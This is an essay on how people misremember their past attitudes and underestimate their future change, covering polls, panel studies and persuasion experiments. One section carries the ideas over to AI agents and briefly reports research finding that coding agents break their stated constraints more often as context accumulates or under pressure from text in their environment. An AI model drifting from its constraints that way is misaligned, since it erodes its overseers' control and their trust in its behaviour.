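# Misremembered past attitudes and the end-of-history illusion

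## Comparing present values with remembered ones

When people try to recall what they once thought about a political question, they tend to give an answer close to what they think now. They also tend to expect that they will change very little in the years ahead. Psychologists and political scientists have studied both tendencies for decades, mostly by interviewing people and then interviewing them again later. The results matter to anyone who wonders whether their own values have changed, because people usually judge this by comparing their present values with the ones they remember, and the accuracy of that comparison depends on their memory.

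Suppose a British woman tells a pollster in 2003 that the invasion of Iraq is right. Over the following years she reads about the unreliable intelligence behind it, and by 2015 she thinks the invasion was wrong. The pollster calls again and asks whether she has changed her mind. She thinks about it honestly and says no, she never liked that war.

Many people seem to have misremembered their past views of the Iraq war. Across 21 polls in 2003, an average of 54% of Britons called the war right, according to YouGov's *To many British people it now feels unimaginable that we ever supported the Iraq war*. In 2015 only 37% said they had thought so at the time. The gap was wider in the United States, where 63% favored sending ground troops in a Gallup poll of February 2003 and 38% remembered supporting the war twelve years later. In YouGov's breakdown of the American answers by party, more than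 half of Democrats had been in favor, but only 19% remembered it. The gap was smaller among Republicans, most of whom still backed the war in 2015, with 84% in favor at the time and two-thirds saying so afterwards.

We would expect that pattern if people's memories follow their current views, but it doesn't prove that they do. The pollsters interviewed different people in 2003 and 2015, so the polls can't show that any particular person misremembered. Some of the 2003 public had died by 2015, and some of the 2015 public had been children in 2003, but age explains little, since leaving out Americans under 30 only raises the 38% to 41%. Some respondents may also have remembered correctly and preferred not to admit it.

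### Attitudes, values and value drift

The woman's view of the war is an attitude, which Tormala and Rucker (2025) define in *Attitudes* as someone's general evaluation of a target, such as a person, policy, brand, or hometown. Surveys usually measure attitudes on a rating scale.

A value is a general principle, such as security or honesty, and is broader than an attitude. Schwartz (2022) writes in *Understanding values* that attitudes usually concern a specific action, object or situation, while values apply across all of them and serve as the standards by which people judge. He adds that people rank their values, and that the ranking guides what they do when two values conflict.

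Value drift is a gradual change in the values a person or an AI system acts on. If Schwartz is right that people rank their values by importance, much of this drift will be a change in the ranking, which is hard to detect by looking back. A man who cared about both security and independence at 25, and still cares about both at 45, can truthfully say that he holds the same values. He may not notice that he now chooses security whenever the two conflict.

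A person's attitude can change without their values changing. The woman may have turned against the war because she learned that the intelligence was bad, while still caring about the same things as before. Most of the human evidence concerns candidates, parties and policies, so applying it to values could overstate or understate how much people misremember them. Values may be steadier than opinions about a politician, which would leave less change to miss. But Schwartz holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, so they may have few memories of them to consult.

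### Measuring how much of a change a person notices

Three numbers describe the woman's situation. P is the answer she gave at the earlier time, as the pollster recorded it. C is her current answer. R is the answer she now recalls having given. From these come:

- actual change = C − P
- perceived change = C − R
- share of change noticed = (C − R) / (C − P)

Suppose a woman rated her support for a war at 8 out of 10 in 2003, rates it at 3 now, and recalls having said 4. Her actual change is 3 − 8 = −5, but her perceived change is 3 − 4 = −1, so she has noticed one fifth of the change. Because 3 and 4 are both on the "against" side of the scale, she thinks it is fair to say she hasn't changed.

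Had she recalled the 8, the share would be 1. Had she recalled a 3, it would be 0. The share can also leave that range: if she recalls a 10 it comes to 1.4, an exaggerated change, and if she recalls a 2 it comes to −0.2, since she now thinks she has warmed to the war slightly. Writing s for the share and rearranging gives

R = s × P + (1 − s) × C

so the recalled answer is a weighted mix of the old answer and the new one, and s is the weight on the old one. Recall bias toward the present, the tendency to remember past attitudes as closer to current ones than they were, means that s is below 1. In one experiment, which Jarrett (2017), in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, describes, students read a text that argued against their view of spanking children, changed their view, and then recalled a starting view that lay closer to the new one than to the original. That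 puts the share below one half.

The measure breaks down when little has changed. If C equals P, the divisor is zero. If they differ by one point, a one-point error in R changes the share from 1 to either 0 or 2. The measure works better for groups than for individuals, but researchers must still separate people whose scores rose from those whose scores fell. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001), in *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?*, telephoned the same Pennsylvania voters in August and October 1996 and had them rate their support for welfare reform from 0 to 100. The average rating rose by less than 2 points, even though individual ratings changed by about 20 points on average, because the increases and decreases mostly canceled out.

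### Why the record has to date from the time

A recollection can't be used to check its own accuracy. The woman may be sincere and confident and still be wrong, and asking her again only produces another R. Her husband's account of what she used to think is also a memory. A record of her answer made in 2003, such as a diary entry, a letter or a pollster's file, can show the error.

A single interview yields only C and R, so it can measure only perceived change. A panel survey, which interviews the same people at two or more times, adds P. Bartels points out in *Three Virtues of Panel Data for the Analysis of Campaign Effects* that a panel lets researchers observe change in the same individuals instead of inferring it from separate samples. The Iraq polls had an average from 2003 and an average recollection from 2015, but no way to match each person's recollection with their earlier answer.

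Surveying the same people more than once lets researchers compare each person's memory of an attitude with the answer they gave at the time. *From Primary to Presidency* followed 602 Americans at three points around the 2016 election, and its abstract reports that those who had changed their opinion of a candidate remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it had been. Most of them did not think their opinion had changed. PsyPost's *2016 election study uncovers surprising unconscious memory shifts among voters* (2023) quotes one reply: "I don't think I feel more positively or negatively with any candidate."

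The Pennsylvania voters' recollections were, if anything, less accurate. Of the 219 people in the first round, 163 also completed the second. On each topic, about half of them had moved by 10 points or more. Yet between 75% and 89%, depending on the topic, said in October that they had not changed. Lowenthal and Loewenstein found no statistically detectable relation between having changed and reporting a change. Based on their figures for welfare reform, 17% of the people who had moved reported a change, compared with 20% of those who had not.

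This comparison may be somewhat unfair to voters, because P is an answer, and answers vary from day to day even when attitudes don't change. Bartels estimated that random noise made up about 25% of the variation in Americans' ratings of the 1980 presidential candidates on a 0–100 scale, and about 40% for ratings of their character and competence. Part of C − P is therefore noise, which voters can't be expected to remember as a change. A third interview helps to separate noise from real change. If January's answers predict September's as well as June's do, the movement between January and June was probably noise, because a real change would have lasted until September.

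Lowenthal and Loewenstein had only two interviews, which they concede makes it hard to separate real change from noise. They argue that the changes were too large and too orderly to be noise alone, since 28% of all ratings moved by at least 20 points and voters with extreme ratings moved least. The size of the changes is a decent argument, but the steadiness of extreme ratings is a weaker one because a rating of 100 can only move down. Panels also lose people between rounds, and a first interview can influence what people say in the next.

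### Forgetting, reconstructing and misjudging the future

Three different failures can lie behind a mistaken "I haven't changed" or "I won't change", and they leave different traces in the data.

People who have simply forgotten an old view will say "don't know" or guess, and their guesses would not lean toward the present answer. People who reconstruct the old view start from the present one and work backward, so their errors lean toward C. The psychologist Michael Ross argued that they do this using an implicit theory, an unstated belief about whether the attitude stays the same or changes over time. Forgetting and reconstruction easily occur together, since people have little reason to reconstruct a view they can still remember. *Vote Recall*, an analysis of 29,955 people in a Dutch panel with 53 rounds of interviews, found that forgetfulness and cognitive bias both contributed to inconsistent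 reports of past votes. So did "nonattitudes", answers with no settled opinion behind them. In those cases there may be no old view to remember. Some psychologists go further and argue that people construct attitudes on the spot whenever someone asks, but Tormala and Rucker report that most researchers think people can store at least some attitudes.

To test whether people misjudge future change, a researcher asks for a forecast, waits, and compares it with what the person later says, rather than with an old answer. The end-of-history illusion is the claimed tendency to expect less personal change than will occur. Lowenthal and Loewenstein also collected forecasts. In August, between 68% and 82% of voters, depending on the topic, thought they would probably stay within 10 points of their current rating, and roughly half did. Still, the forecasts had a weak but detectable relation to what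 happened on two of the five topics, while the recollections had no detectable relation on any.

### What memory is for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that a developer runs in a loop so that it can use tools, read the results and continue with a task. People loosely call several things its memory. One is the weights, the very large collection of numbers, set by training, that determines how the model turns input text into output text. Another is the context, the text the model can read while producing its next output, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls. Du (2026) likens the context to human working memory in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*. Many agents also write notes to files or databases outside the context, which they can read later.

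When a long task fills an agent's limited context, compaction replaces its working history with a shorter summary that fits. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, the company's model Claude writes the summary, which replaces the older turns of the conversation. The developer decides when this happens, or sets a length that triggers it, and can keep the most recent turns word for word.

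Developers can choose whether to keep the original text somewhere else. Cloudflare offers a system that summarizes older messages for the context but keeps the originals, which the developer's code can search. The testing framework in *Compaction*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can warn the model to save notes before the summary replaces its history.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights and so its behavior. It works on a different part of the system from compaction:

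| Part of the agent | Effect of fine-tuning | Effect of compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Changes them | None |
| Context | Text stays the same, though the model may respond to it differently | Replaces older text with a summary |
| Stored notes | Text stays the same, though the model may respond to it differently | None, unless the agent saves new notes first |

In the notation above, fine-tuning can change C while the notes still hold an accurate P. Compaction can distort R without changing the weights. It may also change C, because an agent's behavior depends on its context. *Agent Drift* (2026) stresses that behavior can drift with no change to the weights. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents tended to break their stated constraints more often as context accumulated, particularly under pressure from text in their working environment.

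Researchers measure drift in these systems with the same subtraction. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people a starting set of values, took their value positions in the first two conversations as P, and compared P with their positions over the whole series. On the stricter of two scoring schemes, 1.9% of the simulated people had shifted when GPT-4o played them and 6.4% when the small model Gemma-4-E4B did.

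Measuring an error in the agent's memory requires a different comparison, between R and P. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes estimating the error by turning the agent's current memory and an untouched reference log into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means, and measuring the distance between them. This distance is a rough proxy, because a summary that has lost a single "never" could still have an embedding very close to that of the original.

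### What a "no" is worth

Lowenthal and Loewenstein cite figures from the political scientists Richard Niemi, Richard Katz and David Newman on a national panel of American voters. About 78% of the panel reported the same party allegiance in 1972 and in 1976, and 96% of these people said their allegiance had not changed. Of the people whose reported allegiance had changed, 91% also said it had not.

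A "no" in that panel was usually true, because most people had not switched, but it was almost useless as evidence, because people who had switched said "no" almost as often. When someone sincerely searches their memory and finds no change, the strength of that evidence depends on how often people who did change also find nothing. Nobody can work out that rate by searching their own memory harder. The panel covered only party allegiance over four years. The rates of answering "no" among those who changed and those who didn't may differ more for a conviction that someone has had to defend every week, or for an agent that can reread a log of its earlier answers.

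## How beliefs about personal change shape what people remember

Michael Ross argued in a 1989 article in *Psychological Review* that people build much of their personal history from what they think now and their beliefs about how much such views change. For example, a woman who has forgotten what she told a pollster in 2003 can still give a sensible answer when he asks her about it in 2015, because she knows her current view and has some idea of how much a view like hers tends to shift in twelve years.

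In Ross's account, the woman starts with her present attitude, which she can note without searching her memory. She then applies her implicit theory about whether such an attitude lasts, and infers her old answer from the two. If she thinks her views on war are steady, she will conclude that she opposed the invasion all along. If she thinks something changed her mind, she will conclude that her earlier view was different.

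Ross proposed that people have beliefs about which of their attributes are consistent and about the conditions that lead a person to change. A man may assume that his politics haven't changed since college, and also believe that fatherhood made him patient. Norbert Schwarz (2010), a psychologist who studies how people answer survey questions, writes that such lay theories help determine what "must have been".

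A belief in personal stability can lead people to exaggerate how similar they used to be, according to *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, while a belief that they should have changed can lead them to exaggerate the difference.

The psychologist Anthony Greenwald (1980) had already argued that the ego fabricates and revises a person's history. He coined the phrase "totalitarian ego" because he thought that three common biases in thinking resembled the thought control and propaganda of totalitarian states. Ross's account is less sinister, since the woman may have no stake in having opposed the war and may just be making her best guess.

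### A formula for the recalled answer

Ross stated his theory in words. The following formula is not his, but it makes the consequences easier to see:

R = wM + (1 − w)(C − T)

As before, R is the answer the woman now recalls and C is her current answer. M is the memory trace, or what she still retains of the old answer. T is the change she assumes has occurred, so she would infer C − T if she had no memory of the old answer. The weight w, from 0 to 1, is how much she trusts the trace.

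Her perceived change is C − R. Substituting the formula for R gives

C − R = C − wM − (1 − w)(C − T)

and splitting the first C into wC + (1 − w)C turns this into

perceived change = w(C − M) + (1 − w)T

So the change she perceives is a weighted mix of the change her memory supports and the change she assumed from the start. The table shows cases where the trace is accurate (M = P) but w is only 0.2. The first two rows describe the woman whose support for the war fell from 8 to 3, and the last two describe a student whose rating of his study skills stayed at 5.

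| Actual change | Assumed change (T) | Recalled answer (R) | Perceived change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| −5 | −5 | 8 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | +2 | 3.4 | +1.6 |

When T is 0, the woman notices only a fraction w of the change, so she recalls a 4. When T equals the actual change, she gets the right answer however little she remembers. The student in the last row assumed an improvement, so he remembers one that never took place.

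When the memory trace is accurate, the error in perceived change is (1 − w) times the gap between assumed and actual change. Believing in change therefore doesn't guarantee exaggerating it. If the woman assumes a drop of 3 points, she will perceive a drop of 3.4, which is still less than the real 5. If the trace is gone, w is 0 and her perceived change equals T. Her report then reflects only her theory about herself and contains no information about whether she changed.

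A single recollection isn't enough to determine both w and T. The woman's recalled 4 fits a weight of 0.2 on memory with no assumed change just as well as it fits no memory at all with an assumed drop of 1. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare people who changed by similar amounts but have different beliefs about how much they changed.

### When people remember too much change

Much of the research on remembered attitudes concerns changes that people fail to notice. Goethals and Reckman, for example, changed students' opinions and then asked them to recall their original ones, and Markus compared people's memories of their political attitudes with their answers in earlier interviews. The results fit Ross's theory, but also a simpler one, that people always remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. The simpler theory can't explain why some people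 remember more change than occurred.

In 1984, Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied university students who wanted to improve their study skills. The students first rated their own skills. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a study-skills course or a waiting list, and afterwards asked both groups to recall their original ratings. Students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had. Those on the waiting list showed no systematic error.

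The course-takers also expected better exam grades than the waiting-list students did, but the course had no detectable effect on grades. Six months later, the course-takers remembered their grades from that term as better than they had been. People generally assume that a study skills course will improve their skills, and the course-takers could keep believing this by remembering their original skills as worse than they were.

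Conway and Ross compared the ratings students remembered with the ratings on file, so the recall error stands even if the course helped in ways that grades don't measure. A better objection is that the course taught students what good studying looks like, and they came to see their old habits as worse than they had realized. This would justify judging their old skills more harshly, but the researchers had asked them what they *said* at the time. It is easy to confuse the two questions, and doing so is one way a theory of change can alter a memory.

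People may assume that they have improved even without an obvious reason, such as having taken a course. In *From chump to champ*, Wilson and Ross (2001) reported six studies of how people rate their earlier selves. They proposed that people protect their self-regard by criticizing their distant past selves and praising their recent ones, because a recent self still affects how they see themselves now. In the first two studies, participants were more critical of their distant past selves than of their current selves.

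That result alone could mean that the participants had improved. In Study 3, Wilson and Ross could check this against ratings that people had made at the earlier time. The participants were still critical of their former selves even when those ratings showed no improvement. In two further studies, people saw more improvement in themselves than in acquaintances or siblings over the same period.

How distant a past self feels seems to matter, as well as how much time has actually passed. In one experiment that Lawson describes in *Change Over Time*, participants rated their present selves and their selves of two months earlier on 12 characteristics. Some were told to "think all the way back" to the beginning of term, while others read that the beginning of term was in the recent past. The first group rated their past selves as worse than their present selves, while the second group saw hardly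 any difference. The feeling of distance is only modestly related to actual time, according to *Autobiographical Memory and Conceptions of Self*, so a person can praise or criticize the same former self depending on how remote it feels.

Lawson, then at Gustavus Adolphus College, tried to replicate the effect with 80 students and a gap of about three and a half months, but did not find it overall. Her students rated their past selves somewhat lower on positive traits, but not on negative ones. The wording about distance also did not work as predicted, and students rated the "distant" self as more socially skilled than the "recent" one. This small student project shouldn't count for much against six published studies, but it suggests the effect is not very robust over short periods.

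*A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach, 2024) offers an alternative to the self-regard explanation. It starts from the claims that good traits are more common than bad ones and that bad traits are more varied. A person's past and present selves will therefore tend to share their good traits and differ in their bad ones. Someone who thinks about how she *differs* from her past self will tend to think of something bad, whether or not she wants to feel superior to it.

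The comparison with acquaintances doesn't settle which explanation is right. On average, people say that they themselves are more changeable than others are, as De Castella and Byrne found in a 2015 study that *The Motivated Fluidity of Lay Theories of Change* cites. If so, people will assume a larger T for themselves than for an acquaintance, and will remember more improvement in themselves even if they have no wish to flatter themselves. (Of course, the wish may be why they consider themselves changeable in the first place.)

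Whatever the cause, at least some of the improvement people see in themselves has to be imaginary. *Autobiographical Memory and Conceptions of Self* describes people as seeing themselves improve relative to their peers. Some of them could be right, but everyone in a population can't improve relative to everyone else.

The same person may therefore err in opposite directions, assuming that his opinion of a policy has always been the same but that he has grown as a person. It isn't obvious which assumption he would make about his values, which are partly opinion and partly character. A man who has come to put security ahead of independence might not notice the change, or he might notice it and remember his younger self as more reckless than he was.

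### Beliefs about how memory works

People also have theories about how memory works, and these can change how they see their past even if they assume nothing about how they themselves have changed. Winkielman and Schwarz (2001, *How Pleasant Was Your Childhood?*) asked 395 undergraduates to list events from between the ages of 5 and 10. Half the groups had to list 4 events, which is easy, and the others had to list 12, which is hard.

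The students then read a short passage about why periods of life fade from memory. In one version, unpleasant childhoods fade because people avoid thinking about them. In the other, pleasant childhoods fade because a smooth and uneventful life leaves little to think over. Finally, they answered five questions about how happy their childhood had been, and the researchers combined the answers into an index running from −11 to 19.

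| Events to list | After reading that pleasant childhoods fade | After reading that unpleasant childhoods fade |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (hard) | 11.96 | 10.20 |
| 4 (easy) | 9.82 | 10.58 |

Students who had read that happy childhoods are hard to remember, and then struggled to list 12 events, seem to have inferred from the difficulty that their own childhood was probably happy. Those who read the other passage drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. Among students who listed only 4 events, the pattern reversed, as expected, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

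The experiment can test whether the passages affected students' answers, but not which students were more accurate, because nobody had a record of how happy their childhoods really were. Winkielman and Schwarz assigned the passages at random, so both groups should have had equally happy childhoods on average, and the passage is the most likely reason for the gap. The gap is modest, at about 6% of the index and roughly a third of the typical spread between students, and it barely passes the usual test of statistical significance.

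However, the passage was a weak manipulation, because it told students that the research came from psychotherapy patients and might not apply to them. Winkielman and Schwarz point out that a client in therapy may hear much more confident claims that the mind buries bad memories, and may also be asked to recall many childhood events. Nearly anyone would find that difficult, but the client could take the difficulty as a sign of an unhappy childhood.

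The same reasoning could hide a change of values. A man who can't remember ever disagreeing with his present principles may conclude that he never did. His conclusion relies on the belief that he would remember such disagreements, which he has probably never tested.

### Theories that ignore events and theories that suit the moment

If people chose their theories sensibly, they would assume more change after an upheaval. Romania allows a test of this because the fall of its Communist government in 1989 transformed its politics and economy. *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection* (2000) examined Romanians' memories of their earlier political opinions and of the old prices of common and uncommon products. Their memory for prices was sensitive to the change in the political and economic environment, but their memory for political opinions was not.

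The most obvious explanation is that Romanians allowed for how much prices had changed but not for how much they themselves had changed. If so, even a very large event may not prompt people to question whether their views have stayed the same. But people also often talk about what bread used to cost, while nobody is likely to remind them of what they privately thought about the government. It is also hard to say what counts as a person's "past opinion" under a dictatorship, where people had good reason to hide their real views.

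People can also change their beliefs about personal change without learning anything new about how much people change. Anne Wilson, a coauthor of *From chump to champ*, describes several experiments that show this in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In one, she and her colleagues gave people false test results. Those who were told they had failed became more inclined to say that intelligence can change, although the groups had not differed at the start of the session.

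In another experiment, shortly before a Canadian federal election, Liberal and Conservative voters read embarrassing remarks that one of the leading candidates had made about ten years earlier. Voters who read about their own candidate leaned toward the view that people can change, while those who read about the opponent leaned toward the view that people's core characteristics can't. A third experiment concerned a paroled child sex offender who had shown evidence of rehabilitation. Parents who imagined him moving into their neighborhood became more likely to say that people don't really change, and the more they believed this, the less they accepted the evidence.

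None of these experiments measured how people remember their own past attitudes, so applying the results to memory is an inference. But if T depends on what a person would like to conclude, R will too. Suppose someone asks a politician about an ugly remark he made in 2010. If the remark is undeniable, it suits him to believe that people grow, and he could believe it sincerely. If no one has a recording, it suits him to believe that he has always held the decent views he holds today, and he could sincerely believe that too.

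### Is it reasonable to fill in the past this way?

Reconstructing a past attitude from the present one can be sensible, even though it has looked like a defect so far. A person with a poor memory should rely on her present view, because it is usually a good guide to her old one.

Suppose the woman's memory trace is right on average but noisy, with an error variance of s². (This s measures the size of errors and is not the share of change noticed.) Suppose also that she knows how much views like hers move: by T on average, with a variance of t² around that. If both the errors and the changes follow the normal bell curve, then the estimate of her old answer with the smallest average squared error is the formula given earlier, with the weight

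w = t² / (t² + s²)

She should rely on the trace when views vary a lot in how far they move (t is large), and on her theory when the trace is very noisy (s is large).

If t = 1 and s = 1.7, in points on the rating scale, and T = 0, the best weight on the trace is 1 / (1 + 2.89), or about 0.26. Her typical error would be 1.7 points if she trusted only the trace, 1 point if she assumed that she hadn't changed, and about 0.86 points with the best mix. So a person who notices only a quarter of her own change could be remembering as well as her memory allows, and a recall bias toward the present doesn't by itself show that she is vain or careless. These numbers are only illustrative, but they don't seem unrealistic for a view that someone gave a pollster once and never wrote down.

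I think this reply works as a defense of guessing one's old answer, but much less well as a defense of using that guess to decide whether one has changed.

The rule keeps errors small on average across many attitudes, most of which changed very little. But the woman whose support for the war fell by 5 points is not typical, and the rule would lead her, on average, to perceive a drop of only 1.3 points. Her error would be largest for her biggest change, the one she would most want to know about.

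People can also miss a consistent drift in their attitudes when they judge each change separately. Suppose twenty of a woman's attitudes have each moved one point toward security and away from independence. She perceives a change of about a quarter of a point in each and dismisses them one at a time. If the errors in her memory traces are independent, their average would be off by only about 0.4 points, so she could have detected the drift by considering all twenty attitudes together.

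The rule also needs honest and accurate values of T and t. The voters in Wilson's experiment switched theories depending on whose remarks they were reading, so they were not estimating anything. The students on the study-skills course may have been honest, but they overestimated what the course would do. And if views like the woman's typically move by 3 points, but she thinks they move by 1, she will give her memory a weight of 0.26 when it should be about 0.76.

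She might try to correct this by looking back over her life to see how much her views usually change. But the rule has already shrunk the changes she perceives. Even if her views really move by 1 point, the changes she remembers will typically be about 0.5. If she uses that figure as her new t, the weight on her memory falls from 0.26 to 0.08, and the next time she looks back she will seem to have changed even less.

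## Experiments that change an opinion and then ask for the old one

A panel survey can show that people whose views changed tend to misremember their old ones, but not that the change caused the error, because people with unsettled views might have worse memories of them. Experimenters address this by producing the change themselves. They record an attitude, wait, expose randomly chosen participants to something persuasive, and then ask everyone for both their current attitude and their original answer. Because the participants are chosen at random, a sizable difference between the groups' recalled attitudes must come from the persuasion.

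Daryl Bem and H. K. McConnell published an early experiment of this kind in 1970. They wanted to explain why people who write an essay against their own opinion often end up agreeing with the essay. According to cognitive dissonance theory, the conflict between essay and opinion is uncomfortable, and people change their opinion to relieve it. Bem thought people instead infer their attitudes from what they have just done, much as an onlooker would. If he was right, the old opinion plays little part, and people may not even have it in mind.

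Bem and McConnell asked students how much control students should have over the courses their university offered, and later had them write essays against student control. When the researchers then asked for the original answers, the students misremembered them as matching their new attitudes.

This fit Bem's theory but didn't refute dissonance theory, since people could forget their old opinion after discomfort had led them to change it. Greenwald (1975) describes testing the two theories against each other by reminding people of their original attitude. Dissonance theory predicts that they will then change more, because the clash is more obvious, while Bem's theory predicts that they will change less. Under both theories, the reminder affects the current attitude. *Information about Past Beliefs Influences Current Beliefs* (Hart, Russell and colleagues, 2022) reports such an influence for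 beliefs about gun control. An experimenter who wants to measure the current attitude (C) without this influence therefore has to ask for it before showing people their old answers. Someone who rereads an old diary to check whether their opinions have drifted may change them slightly by reading it.

Goethals and Reckman (1973) used a discussion instead of an essay. They asked high school students about social issues, including whether school busing should be used to achieve racial integration. The students came back a couple of weeks later, according to *Our Secret Attitude Changes*. The researchers put them in small groups with others who shared their view on busing. Each group also included a confederate, who secretly worked for the researchers and argued strongly for the other side. The students tended to move toward the confederate's position. Wolfe and Williams (2018) report in *Poor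 metacognitive awareness of belief change* that the students' recollections of their original attitudes were closer to their new attitudes than to the original ones.

A teenager who has just been persuaded to change their mind in front of like-minded classmates may not want to admit it, so some of these students could have remembered their old opinions but misreported them. This is less likely in an experiment where people read alone.

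### Misremembered behavior

Michael Ross, Cathy McFarland and Garth Fletcher (1981) asked people to recall their past behavior rather than their past attitudes. In one experiment, participants heard a message for or against frequent toothbrushing, then reported how often they had brushed in the previous two weeks. Those who heard the message against it reported brushing less than those who heard the message for it.

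Nobody had counted how often the participants brushed, but the experimenters assigned the messages at random, so the two groups should have brushed about equally often. At least one group must therefore have been wrong, though we can't tell which. Some participants may also have adjusted their answers to agree with a message the experimenters seemed to endorse.

The result matters because remembered behavior may not be an independent check on a remembered attitude. A woman who wonders whether she has become less generous might try to recall how often she used to give money away. If her current attitude toward giving affects that memory too, she would need records such as bank statements to check whether she has changed.

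### The spanking experiments

Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams, psychologists at Grand Valley State University in Michigan, ran the spanking study mentioned earlier. Strictly speaking, it measured a belief rather than an attitude, since a person can think spanking works and still dislike it. Students rated how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 ("completely disbelieve") to 9 ("completely believe").

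The students gave their first ratings among unrelated questions in an online survey at the start of the semester. Wolfe and Williams invited only those who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. The 128 who took part in Experiment 1 came to the laboratory 7 to 11 weeks later. Of these, 72 believed in spanking and 56 didn't. Each read a text on the research, about 1,900 words long, that argued either that spanking is effective or that it isn't. Wolfe and Williams assigned the texts at random, so about half the students read one that opposed their belief.

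After a break and some tests of memory and comprehension, the students rated their belief again on a sheet of paper. The experimenter took the sheet away and handed them another with instructions to circle the number they had chosen at the beginning of the semester.

Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' ratings so that a low number always means a strong belief in the student's original direction, which keeps opposite moves from canceling out. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 117 new students, a gap of 6 to 10 weeks and a printed text that they could underline. The averages were:

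| Group | Initial (P) | After reading (C) | Recalled (R) | Actual change | Perceived change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 1, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 2, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

In Experiment 1, students who read an opposing text moved by 1.79 points but perceived a move of 0.44, about a quarter of the actual change. The share in Experiment 2 was also about a quarter. On average, the students became less sure of their opinions but did not switch sides, since their final rating of about 4 was still on their original side of the midpoint, 5. They remembered being less sure at the start than they had been.

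### Regression to the mean

A quarter is probably too low, because of how Wolfe and Williams chose their students. Suppose a student usually answers 4 but varies by a point from day to day. She gets an invitation if she happens to tick 3 at the start of the semester, but not if she ticks 4 or 5. The invited group therefore contains many people whose first answer was stronger than usual for them. Because of regression to the mean, their second answers will be milder on average, even if they have read nothing in between.

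If the typical rating in the whole pool is m, and r is the correlation between two ratings by people whose views haven't changed, the expected second rating is

m + r × (first rating − m)

If m is 5, the midpoint, and the correlation is 0.85, a group that starts at 2.06 should average 5 − 0.85 × 2.94, or about 2.50, when measured again. The students in Experiment 1 who read a text supporting their belief averaged 2.48. Regression is the obvious explanation for the drift, since a text that agrees with someone shouldn't make them less sure, though an unconvincing one could.

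No one could be expected to remember this drift, any more than the day-to-day noise in the Pennsylvania voters' ratings, so counting it makes the students' memories look worse than they are.

Random assignment solves most of this, because both groups should regress by the same amount. Subtracting the supporting-text group from the opposing-text group removes it:

- difference in actual change: 1.79 − 0.42 = 1.37
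- difference in perceived change: 0.44 − 0 = 0.44
- share noticed: 0.44 / 1.37 = 0.32

So the students noticed roughly a third of the change that came from reading an opposing text instead of a supporting one. The same calculation for Experiment 2 gives 0.54 / 1.42, or 0.38.

Even this comparison isn't perfect, since the supporting text may have strengthened some beliefs and hidden part of the regression. If r was only 0.75, in line with Bartels's estimate that a quarter of the variation in ratings of presidential candidates is noise, the opposing-text group would have drifted by about 0.7 points without reading anything. If they noticed none of that drift, they would have noticed about 40% of the remaining 1.1 points. A third group that read about something unrelated would have shown the drift directly. But under any of these assumptions, the students missed more than half of the change.

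### How far to trust the result

The second experiment produced similar results to the first, which is reassuring, but the same team ran it at the same university with the same two texts. The published statistics also seem to contain some errors. For Experiment 2, the paper gives the overall average of the recalled ratings as 3.30, the same as the average after reading. The group averages of 3.48 and 2.75 could produce that figure only if three-quarters of the students had read the opposing text. The group averages seem sound, since the differences of 1.37 and 1.42 match figures from a separate analysis in the paper.

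Wolfe and Williams put some weight on that analysis, which found that the students whose beliefs changed most also misremembered most. But some correlation would appear even if changing one's mind had no effect on memory, because the researchers calculated both the change and the recall error as differences from the same initial rating. If a student means 3 but accidentally ticks 1, then later ticks 3 and recalls 3, that one mistake produces two points of change and two points of recall error. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem.

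Students wrote down their current belief just before trying to recall the old one, so they might also have copied their first answer or wanted to seem consistent. In later research, Wolfe, Williams and other colleagues varied the order of the two questions and found that it made no difference to either answer.

Students who understood or remembered the text better were not detectably better at remembering their old belief. The study provides no evidence that careful readers can tell when a text has changed their minds, but it doesn't rule this out. With about 60 students in each group, it could detect only correlations of about 0.25 or more.

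Wolfe and Williams suggest that the students' memories leaned toward the present because the text was fresh in their minds and dominated what they drew on to answer. They also consider Ross's explanation that the students assumed their beliefs were stable, which in the earlier weighting formula means an assumed change of zero. Both explanations could be true. The students may also have had little to remember, since some probably had no opinion about spanking until the survey asked for one.

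In follow-up work on gun control, an opposing text again changed people's beliefs more than a supporting one. *Does Misinformation About Past Beliefs Influence Current Beliefs?* also reports, from interim data, that 80% of participants shown a false version of their earlier belief accepted it as their own. This result is close to what psychologists call choice blindness.

### Asking people directly whether they changed their minds

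It would be simpler to ask people whether something changed their mind than to ask them to recall their old opinion, and pollsters often do. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a polling firm asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely", which appalled some commentators.

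Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters were mostly saying that they supported Moore anyway. People often answer the question they would like to answer instead of the one they were asked, which survey researchers call response substitution. Here, the voters reported how much they supported Moore, and the pollster recorded it as a change.

To test this, Graham and Coppock measured how much a piece of information really changed people's attitudes. They chose facts that few respondents would have known, showed them to a random half of one group, and compared the two halves. Other respondents read the same facts and answered the usual "more or less likely" question. One of the facts was an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota.

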